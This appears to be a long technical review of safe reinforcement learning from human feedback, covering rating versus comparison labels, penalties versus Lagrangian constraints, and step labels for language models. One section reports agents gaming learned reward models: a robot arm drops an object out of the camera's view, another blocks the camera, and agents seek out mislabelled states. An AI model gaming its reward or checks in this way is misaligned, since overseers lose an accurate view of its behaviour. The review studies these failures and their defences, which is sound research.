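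People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. For Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. The agents trained on ratings did about as well as the others on Cheetah and at least as well on the swimming task. For the backflip, the researchers watched videos of the best agents and thought the one trained on ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

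In a questionnaire, participants said comparisons were more demanding than ratings and that they felt more insecure and discouraged while making them. They also thought they had done better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The evidence on returns is weaker than the evidence on speed. White and colleagues report averages and standard errors for six or seven people per task, without significance tests. One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah agent with a final return below −10, while every other Cheetah agent finished above zero, usually above 20. When the researchers looked only at the three most successful participants in each task, ratings consistently outperformed comparisons. That may be a fair way to exclude people who misunderstood the task, but it also excludes failures, which are the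 main concern for a safety system. The participants also weren't judging safety, since the aim was for the robots to move well.

### The opposite result in the racing game

Kazantzidis and colleagues found that comparisons worked better. Their labeller took 1.66 seconds to give a coarse label and 7.09 seconds to make a plain comparison, so they plotted results against labelling time instead of the number of answers. After 20 minutes, all the agents trained on comparisons had considerably higher returns than DROS, the agent trained on coarse labels from the same human-driven simulations.

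The two studies are easier to reconcile once the amount of behaviour behind each answer is taken into account.

| Judgement | Time | Steps judged | Steps judged per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in the 20-person study | 4.3 s | 50 | 700 |
| Comparison in the 20-person study | 6.9 s | 100 | 870 |
| Coarse label in the racing game | 1.7 s | 1 | 36 |
| Comparison in the racing game | 7.1 s | 40 | 340 |

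A comparison took about seven seconds in both studies, but the time needed for the other format differed. White and colleagues' participants judged a whole clip in 4.3 seconds, while the racing labeller went through a clip step by step and needed about 81 seconds for 49 labels. The same person could have made 11 comparisons in that time.

An hour of labelling covered 45 clips in one case and 500 pairs in the other. The ten simulated drives contain about 10,000 steps. The 45 clips contain 2,250 steps, less than a quarter of that total, while the 500 pairs contain 20,000, enough to show every step twice on average. Labelling neighbouring steps also adds very little, because a car in the middle of the grass at one step will almost certainly still be there at the next.

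The racing result is therefore evidence against labelling every step, but not against giving the whole clip one quick label of "good", "neutral" or "unsafe". Neither study tested such labels against comparisons on driving.

Coarse labels don't distinguish between segments in the same class, which may also have held back the agents trained on them. In comparisons, the labeller preferred the car that covered more ground. This was useful information because the game's score mostly measures how much new road a car covers.

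### Was it a fair contest?

Kazantzidis and colleagues report no significance test between coarse labels and plain comparisons. They test DROS against DROPJ, the method that adds questions about safety, and find that DROPJ had a higher return (p = 0.0002) and spent less time on the grass (p = 0.0149). DROPe, which uses comparisons with an "equally good" option, had a higher average return than DROPJ, so it would probably have beaten DROS too. But each p-value comes from comparing ten drives by one trained agent with ten by another, so it doesn't account for differences between labellers.

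The methods differed in other ways besides the type of label. The coarse-label clips were 50 steps long and the comparison clips 20. The coarse-label agents planned 25 steps ahead and the comparison agents 15. Their reward networks also had different sizes and training settings. The researchers chose each planning distance by brief experiment, which is reasonable if the aim is to get the best from each method, but it makes the effect of the labels harder to isolate.

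A larger problem is that the two kinds of agent had different incentives to stay off the grass. In the comparisons, the labeller was told to prefer a car that stayed on the road over one that touched the grass. As with strict clip ratings, fitting those answers requires the penalty for even a brief touch to be larger than the reward a fast car can gain in 20 steps, or about six tiles. With the coarse-label constants, six tiles earn 60 points and a step on the grass loses one.

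This can't easily explain the gap in return. The constants matched the researchers' grading score, so if anything they should have raised the coarse-label agents' return. The comparison of time on the grass, however, is close to meaningless as a test of coarse labels, because the researchers had given those agents only a small penalty for grass.

They tried 16 combinations of DROPJ's two main settings but list only one set of constants for the coarse labels. It's a pity they didn't also try a penalty of −10 or −100, which would have needed only more test drives.

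### Tests with simulated answers

Simulated studies can compare more kinds of feedback because programs can answer thousands of questions. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, their ranking method for ratings, against three comparison-based algorithms and the older rating method on six robot tasks. Each algorithm received the same number of answers. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others in three tasks and reached a higher final return in four.

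Matching effort by the number of answers is debatable. It favours comparisons in one respect, because each comparison requires a person to watch two clips and each rating only one. But a plain comparison conveys at most one bit of information, while a rating on an eight-point scale can convey three. R4 also received more of its ratings early in training. The competing methods did worse on that schedule, so Kharyal and colleagues ran them on their usual schedules.

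Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, with six simulated kinds in ten environments. These were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of judgement about groups of similar situations. For each kind, they trained a reward model on a large fixed dataset, usually 10,000 segments, and then used that model to train an agent. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Judgements about groups of situations generally did best, although they would be hard to collect from real people.

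Metz and colleagues also added errors to the answers. The rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both became much less accurate, so neither format has an obvious advantage when people make mistakes. They also found that a reward model could closely match the true reward and still train a poor agent. The format that leads to more accurate reward predictions may therefore still produce a worse agent.

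Simulations can't show whether ratings are easier for people than comparisons. Eight participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study put the workload of rating clips at a low 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody in that study tried comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of comparison-based algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms on anyone but themselves.

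A better interface may reduce the seven seconds needed per comparison. In the user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts spent 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise tool and 21 minutes with one for comparing whole groups of clips. All but one expressed more preferences with the group tool, and the error rate was slightly lower, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%.

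### Asking about safety first

A labeller can also give both kinds of answer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, had already combined preferences with reasons, which they call justifications. In that version, the person chose between two actions and added a warning if either was unsafe. DROPJ applies the idea to clips, asking for a preference only if both are safe, and stores the result as a number μ:

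| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | no question | 1 |
| safe | safe | first | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | neither | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | no question | 0.5 |
| safe | safe | second | 0.25 |
| unsafe | safe | no question | 0 |

The reward model learns from these numbers through the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the predicted probability that the first clip wins, the loss for one pair is

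$$L=-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P)$$

This is lowest when P equals μ, which fixes the gap between the two predicted returns:

$$\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For μ = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. For μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training therefore keeps the gap between a faster car and a slower one moderate, but doesn't limit the gap between road and grass. In plain comparisons, every preference is labeled 1 or 0, so training makes both gaps as large as it can.

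DROPJ's extra questions added only half a second per pair over DROPe, bringing the average to 7.88 seconds. The increase was small partly because the labeller skips the preference question whenever a clip is unsafe. This suggests that judging a whole clip's safety takes very little extra time once somebody has watched it.

In the driving task, Kazantzidis and colleagues measured an average return of 2,423 for DROPe, with 6.3% of steps on the grass. DROPJ's return was 2,097, and its time on the grass was zero to three decimal places. Both differences were significant after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.0058 for return and p = 0.0215 for grass). Against DROP, which has no "equally good" button, only the reduction in grass was significant (p = 0.0036, compared with p = 0.1624 for return). The researchers saw the DROPJ car slow down for bends that the other cars took too fast. Keeping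 the car on the road seems worth a loss of about 13% in return.

DROPJ still discards some of the information the labeller provides. It labels a pair of unsafe clips 0.5, the same as a pair of equally good ones, so the reward model never learns which pairs were "both bad", a judgement that comparisons lack. The 0.5 label also pulls the returns of two unsafe clips together, even if one car brushed the kerb and the other spent the whole clip in a field.

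### A theorem that isn't one

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Its one condition is that the weight for safety (1 in the table above) is larger than the weight for ordinary preferences (0.75) and that both are above 0.5.

They base their proof on how strongly each example changes the model. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap in returns is |P − μ|. When the model favors neither option (P = 0.5), this size is 0.5 for a safety example with μ = 1 and 0.25 for an ordinary preference with μ = 0.75. They conclude that the trained model will prioritize safety.

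The conclusion about behaviour doesn't follow from the gradients. The safety example has the larger gradient near P = 0.5, but when P reaches 0.9, its gradient is 0.1 and the ordinary example's is 0.15. The total effect also depends on how many examples of each kind there are, and an agent's choices depend on the rewards at the end of training rather than on how quickly they got there.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also provide results that make the theorem hard to accept. They trained agents with different weights on 500 pairs:

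| Ordinary weight | Safety weight | Average return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4% |

The first row is equivalent to DROPe. All the other rows meet the theorem's condition, yet the last two agents spent far more time on the grass than DROPe did. The theorem doesn't precisely define "prioritise", so these results may not strictly contradict it, but the theorem isn't a reliable guide for choosing weights for a real car.

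The formula for the gap may explain why a safety weight of 1 worked so much better than 0.9. With 0.9, the target gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one is 2.2, whether the unsafe car touched the grass for one step or for all 20. This leaves the model little room to score a long excursion much lower than a short one. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers didn't test it. The experiments still provide good evidence for using the safety questions, as long as the safety weight is 1.

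### More than one kind of danger

In the harder game with potholes and other cars, the labeller names the most serious problem in either clip and then chooses the clip they prefer. Each problem has its own weight, so a preference based on a crash can count more than one based on grass.

When the researchers added only potholes, safety weights of 1 and an ordinary weight of 0.75 reduced both kinds of violation compared with setting all weights to 1. The return also rose, because the car got stuck less often. With the pothole weight lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight instead had the opposite effect. Such small changes matter because a weight of 1 sets no limit on the gap, while 0.95 limits it to about 2.9.

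With other cars on the road too, reducing the ordinary weight to 0.75 no longer gave a clear improvement, because the car had fewer collisions but drove onto grass and into potholes more often. Lowering the weight for collisions to 0.98 also made the car hit slightly more potholes, since other cars sometimes knocked it into them.

The labeller can now say what kind of danger occurred, but the researcher still chooses how much each kind matters, much as they would when setting reward constants. Labelling time also grew from about an hour to nearly four hours, because this version used 1,500 pairs at nine seconds each.

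In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) have people judge which of two clips is better at the task and, separately, whether each clip is safe. An unsafe clip can therefore win the comparison and still be labelled unsafe, and both clips in a pair can be labelled unsafe. Their method, PreSa, trains the agent directly on both sets of answers, without a reward model, and uses the safety labels as a constraint. They report safe behaviour and high rewards with both simulated and human feedback. But each safety label still covers a whole clip, so PreSa too has to separate a brief unsafe action from the harmless actions around it.

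## Should unsafe behaviour be a penalty or a limit?

ReQueST turns the label "unsafe" into a negative reward, which a racing agent can offset by reaching more new tiles. PreSa and RLSF instead record unsafe behaviour as a separate cost. The agent has to keep that cost below a limit while it maximises the task reward, so extra tiles can't make up for going over the limit.

The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function C and a limit d to the ordinary one. The agent looks for the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

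$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

where J_R is the expected return. If every unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, J_C is the average number of unsafe steps per run.

### Two routes

Suppose a car can take a short route that returns 30 but includes four unsafe steps, or a long route that returns 20 and includes none. With a penalty of w per unsafe step, the short route is worth 30 − 4w, which equals 20 when w is 2.5. The agent always takes the short route if w is below 2.5 and always takes the long one if w is above it.

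Now suppose the designer sets a limit of one unsafe step per run on average. If the agent takes the short route on a share p of its runs, it averages 4p unsafe steps per run and a return of 20 + 10p. The best it can do is take the short route on a quarter of its runs, which meets the limit exactly and gives an average return of 22.5. It still makes four unsafe steps on each of those runs, because the limit applies only to the average. That may be acceptable if an unsafe step means brushing the kerb, but not if it means hitting a cyclist.

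A penalty has a different weakness, which appears if we add a middle route that returns 24 with two unsafe steps. This route beats the short route only if w is above 3, and the long route only if w is below 2, so no penalty makes it the best choice. As the designer raised the penalty, the car would switch directly from four unsafe steps to none. A limit of two unsafe steps per run would select the middle route. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar mathematical example and argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

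### How training adjusts the penalty

The usual way to enforce a limit is to let training find the penalty. The Lagrangian combines return and cost in one expression:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. The update is

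$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

where Ĵ_C is the average cost of recent runs and η is a step size. The number λ, called the multiplier, rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". RLSF uses this procedure with PPO, a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

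The table shows the update applied to the short and long routes with a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.4, assuming the agent switches completely to the better route after each update.

| Round | λ | Short route after penalty | Choice | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | short | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 25.2 | short | 4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 20.4 | short | 4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 15.6 | long | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 17.2 | long | 0 |
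| 6 | 2.8 | 18.8 | long | 0 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 20.4 | short | 4 |

From round 3 onwards, the pattern repeats every four rounds, with an average of exactly one unsafe step per run. But within any one round, the agent always takes the same route, either the short one or the long one. A developer who stops training after round 7 gets a car that takes four unsafe steps on every run.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a sequence of policies meets the limit in the long run and earns close to the best possible return, but that no single policy in it is guaranteed to do either. They therefore train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. In the route example, the deployed car would keep switching, and one trip in four would be unsafe.

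Real agents change more gradually and can choose at random, but their training oscillates too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that these oscillations cause violations during training. The plain update responds only to the accumulated excess, so the car in the table makes 12 unsafe steps before λ is high enough. The paper adds one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing.

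Two papers from 2026 continue work on this problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds an estimate of outside disturbances to the update and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses a network to give each state its own multiplier, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. The network can make the oscillation worse, partly because it may spread the penalty to safe states close to the hazard. The method therefore adds an immediate response to violations, much as Stooke and colleagues did for a single multiplier.

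### Choosing a limit

A limit is easier to discuss than a penalty. Anyone can check whether a car averages more than one unsafe step per run, but a penalty of 2.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards. Ramirez and colleagues also point out that raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning.

They tested how hard penalties and limits are to tune on a small classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the Lagrangian method did. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, so the result mainly shows that a limit is more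 convenient to tune. They also acknowledge that penalties suit soft preferences with no clear threshold, which arguably include avoiding grass in a racing game.

A single limit ignores severity, just as a single penalty does, but the model allows several cost functions, each with its own limit. If labellers name the kind of danger, a designer could allow ten steps on the grass and no collisions without deciding how many steps on the grass are as bad as one collision.

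### Stricter limits

Several stricter requirements restrict the bad runs and not just the average. The table applies four requirements to the short and long routes.

| Requirement | Largest share of short-route runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unsafe step on average | 25% | 22.5 |
| At most 1 unsafe step in 90% of runs | 10% | 21 |
| At most 1 on average in the worst tenth of runs | 2.5% | 20.25 |
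| At most 1 in every run | 0% | 20 |

The second row is the form Low and colleagues use for TraCeS. Their labels record only whether a run was acceptable, not its cost, so they require at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, with no limit on how bad the rest can be. The third row limits the conditional value-at-risk, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the average over the worst tail of outcomes. The last row requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an almost-sure constraint. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also covers limits that apply at every step, even during training.

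An ordinary limit on the average can do the work of a stricter one if the designer chooses the costs well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies its theory to humanoid and aerial robots, gives each unsafe state a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T+1), and requires an average total of at most zero. A run has T + 1 states, so if N of them are unsafe, the total is N − δ. The limit therefore means that the average of N is at most δ. Since every run with an unsafe state has an N of at least 1,

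$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe state})\le \mathbb{E}[N]\le\delta$$

Standard algorithms can then limit the probability of an accident, but the result is extra caution. With δ at 10%, the car may take the short route on only 2.5% of runs, because each one counts four times toward the limit. Discounting also weakens the guarantee slightly, unless the designer tightens the limit.

Stricter limits also need more evidence. If a car completes 300 test runs without an accident, a developer can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free runs. Some limits are impossible to meet from the agent's current state. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula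 1 driver has no safe action left.

### Guarantees from yes-or-no labels

The Lagrangian method allows violations while the multiplier is still adjusting. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents an algorithm called SABRE that never takes an unsafe action, even in training, provided its assumptions hold. Between runs, it can query a person about whether an action would be safe in a state it has visited. It keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with all the answers so far, and takes only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe.

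For example, suppose each candidate rule sets a top speed for entering a bend, and a person has said that 40 km/h is safe and 70 is not. The true limit is between the two, so the agent stays at 40. If it asks about 55 and the answer is "safe", it can drive at 55, and the uncertain range halves. Five such questions narrow the range from 30 km/h to under 1.

This halving keeps the number of questions low. SABRE also uses actions it knows to be safe to seek out states where the candidates disagree, so it doesn't wait to meet them by chance. If ε is the acceptable shortfall in return and H the length of a run, Bennett and colleagues prove that, ignoring smaller factors,

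$$\text{labels}\;\propto\;H^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\qquad\text{but}\qquad\text{runs}\;\propto\;H^4/\varepsilon\ \text{or more}$$

A tenfold smaller ε therefore requires at least ten times as many runs but only a fixed number of extra labels. In a test on a small artificial task with five steps per run, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs, reached a near-optimal return and requested labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

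The guarantee holds only if the true safety rule is among the candidates, every answer is correct, and the agent knows at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still for a cleaning robot. One wrong answer is enough to break the guarantee. If the true speed limit is 50 and the person calls 55 safe, SABRE permanently discards the true rule and may enter the bend at 55. Such errors are likely because people disagree about near misses. SABRE also asks about actions that the agent hasn't taken, so the person has no recording to watch.

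Wachi and colleagues drop the assumption that every state has a known safe action, which is false for the car at the wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, has to keep every remaining step safe with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(\text{all steps from } t \text{ to } T \text{ are safe}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Small risks add up over a run, so a 99% chance of getting through 50 independent steps safely requires each step to be 99.98% safe. LoBiSaRL makes a pessimistic estimate of how safe the current action is, then subtracts the most that safety could decline over the rest of the run. The possible decline depends on how far the agent departs from a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. An agent with less safety margin has to stay closer to that policy.

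Wachi and colleagues tested it in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Each run lasted 50 steps, and moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time.

| Agent | Reward, relative to ignoring safety | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about a tenth. However, the grids suited the method, because the researchers generated the grids' safety rules from the type of formula that LoBiSaRL assumes, a logistic function of known features. LoBiSaRL tolerates random noise in the labels, but it receives a label after every step, far more than a person could provide for long. For a car with a camera, nobody knows in advance which features of the image determine safety, so the theory is more useful there as a list of what can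 go wrong than as a guarantee.

### Agents that exploit the classifier

All these limits apply to the learned cost. Suppose a classifier recognises only one of the four unsafe steps on the short route. The learned cost is then 1, which meets the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the agent takes the short route every time, with four unsafe steps per run.

Even rare classifier errors matter, because the agent searches for high reward. A classifier that mislabels one state in a thousand looks very accurate on a random sample, but an agent that compares thousands of plans can find the mislabelled state and return to it. Under a penalty, the agent gains most from unsafe states that the classifier labels good, while a limit lets it enter any unsafe state that the classifier labels safe.

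Xu and Denil (2019) give examples of this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on camera images with known rewards, then kept the models fixed and let agents maximise the predicted reward. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving. A robot arm that had to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In a block-stacking task, the arm blocked the camera.

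The most direct defence is to keep labelling what the agent does. ReQueST does this with its highest-reward clips, and RLSF does it with runs that reach unfamiliar states. Xu and Denil show by example why a fixed model is risky, but they didn't test how many new labels would have solved the problem. A fixed model can still work well, as RLSF's did when Chirra and colleagues used it to train a second robot.

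Xu and Denil's own defence needs no new labels. They train a second classifier, D, to recognise states where the reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. The labelled states serve as examples of reliable ones. Some of the agent's own states resemble the labelled data and some don't. If D is trained to treat them all as unreliable, it learns to reject everything except the labelled images.

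Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this by estimating how much of the mixture is reliable. Let η be that share. Let L₁ and L₀ be the average loss when D's target is "reliable" and "unreliable", on either the labelled states P or the agent's states U. Training minimises

$$\eta\,L_1(P)+\big[L_0(U)-\eta\,L_0(P)\big]$$

The bracket is the loss from calling all the agent's states unreliable, minus the part that comes from the reliable ones. This leaves the loss on the unreliable states, although nobody has labelled any. With a neural network the bracket can become negative, which is impossible for a real loss, so Xu and Denil limit how far it can fall.

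In the lifting task, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the stacking task, they kept improving after agents with the simpler version of D had started to get worse. Xu and Denil also tried using the lowest prediction of several reward models. This helped at first in the walking task, but the agent later got worse because it reached states where none of the models was reliable.

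The weak point is that η is unknown. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, and D rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. η should also rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it constant. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same correction to a classifier that has examples of success but no labelled failures, and also fixes η at 0.5.

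The defence needs a change for safety labels, because Xu and Denil assume in their formula that rewards are never negative, so zero is the worst reward. With the Car Racing constants, zero is better than the −1 for grass, and an agent could escape a penalty by moving into a state that D doesn't recognise. A safer rule would give unrecognised states the lowest reward, or a cost of 1. The agent would then also avoid harmless unfamiliar places, unless people labelled some clips from them.

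### When the colours change

A classifier can also fail when conditions differ from its training data, even if the agent isn't searching for its errors. Kazantzidis and colleagues published tests of this in July 2026. They altered the racing game after training and observed two agents with reward models learned from comparisons, DROPe and DROPJ. They describe the results but give no figures.

- Driving the track in the opposite direction or on a wider road caused little trouble.
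- With a larger car, performance dropped slightly.
- On a narrower road, DROPe couldn't stay on the road unless the researchers retuned its planner. DROPJ, which had learned from the safety questions, tried to stay on even when the car barely fitted.
- With a new colour for either the grass or the road, the agents remained competitive. With new colours for both, performance dropped sharply.

Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward models had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. One familiar colour was enough to guide the car, but with neither, the reward models could no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones. The world model may also have contributed to the failure by predicting the car's path wrongly, since it too had been trained only on the usual colours.

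The July tests didn't include the agents trained with good, neutral and unsafe labels. A classifier would probably be vulnerable to the same failure, because it also works from compressed frames and colour separates grass from road almost perfectly in its training data. The tests don't show whether it would be more or less vulnerable than a model learned from comparisons. A researcher could find out without any driving by recolouring already labelled frames and counting how many predictions change.

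If many do, the same frames can be used to fix the problem. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying the colours, textures and lighting in the recordings from the start, or adding a few new recordings and judgements later. With step labels, recolouring needs no extra labelling, because a car on brown grass is still on the grass. The world model would also have to train on the recoloured recordings.

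## How are such labels used for language models?

People label a chatbot's behaviour in much the same way as they label driving. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. A single token is usually too small to judge, like one wrist movement of a robot scrambling eggs, so the labels cover a line of reasoning, a whole response, or a tool call, in which an AI agent does something like send an email or run a command.

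### Steps in a mathematical solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, an influential set of step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 maths solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. These instructions resemble those of the racing game, with a useful new equation in place of a new tile and a restatement of the question in place of staying on visited road.

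Lightman and colleagues used "negative" for wrong steps and also for correct steps that were hard to check. "Neutral" again had more than one meaning. They used it both for correct steps that made no progress and for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

They left open how much a neutral step was worth until they used the reward model. The model predicts the probability of each label for each step, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores, as in the product rule for safe segments. The researcher can count the neutral probability either way:

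| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score, neutral as positive | Score, neutral as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Step 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Step 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Whole solution | | | | 0.84 | 0.22 |

Whether neutral counts as positive or negative matters a great deal in this invented example, but it hardly mattered in the actual test. For each of 500 problems, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time with neutral as positive and 77.4% with neutral as negative, a difference of four problems. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores gave 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively.

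Neutral steps caused more trouble when people built solutions one step at a time. In an early phase, labellers chose among several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues then switched to labelling complete solutions and stopping at the first negative step. That label marks where the solution went wrong, so the reward model doesn't have to infer it from a single label for the whole solution.

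"Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. ReQueST searches for high-reward clips for the same purpose, but with these solutions an automatic check of the answer also shows that the reward model missed a mistake. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

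The step labels also worked better than labels that recorded only whether the final answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose among solutions to questions from recent maths, physics and chemistry exams. The model trained on step labels chose solutions with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final-answer labels. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller test that used identical solutions for both. In all these tests the reward model only chose among finished solutions, and nobody trained a language model to maximise its score. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using step labels to filter solutions than for using them as a training reward.

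### What came after PRM800K

Later work has tried to avoid the cost of human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes methods that construct step labels automatically, and others that extend this approach to agents. An agent's action is seldom clearly right or wrong, so the agent methods estimate its value from the outcome of the run. This brings back the credit assignment problem that human step labels had avoided.

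*VersaPRM* (2025) applies the three classes outside mathematics, using synthetic reasoning data. Its middle class, "OK", covers correct steps that are redundant or make only partial progress. A step that corrects an earlier mistake can also count as "good", whereas a car heading back to the road gets no credit while it is still on the grass.

For proofs, a program can supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts it. These labels can also be wrong if the translation is faulty. One step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the relevant theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library didn't accept, so the step got the label "incorrect".

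The definition of an error also matters. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, while the test set ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of steps that LeanPRM's model flagged before the one marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379 across three checkpoints. The difference in definitions may explain this, though nobody has checked the early flags.

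### A safety label that fixes zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined absolute labels with comparisons, both for whole responses. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harm. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and response B gives a well-organised answer, so B is ranked as both more helpful and more harmful.

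The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a separate cost model C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison, which depends only on the gap between the two costs. The other terms use the safety labels to push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

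Suppose the cost model gives B a cost of 2 and A, the refusal, a cost of −1. The second column adds 3 to both costs.

| Term | B = 2, A = −1 | B = 5, A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B is more harmful than A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B is unsafe | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| A is safe | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| Total loss | 0.49 | 2.18 |

The comparison fits equally well in both cases. Only A's safety label shows that a cost of 2 is wrong for a refusal, and training will push the cost back below zero.

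Two unsafe responses here can both have positive costs and still differ in severity, unlike two unsafe clips under DROPJ. The cost model trained on data from all rounds predicted 86% of the safety labels but only 70% of the harm rankings, which may mean that people were also less reliable about severity.

Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, using the Lagrangian method. Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. The researchers can lower the limit to allow for this, but a very harmless response still offsets a harmful one.

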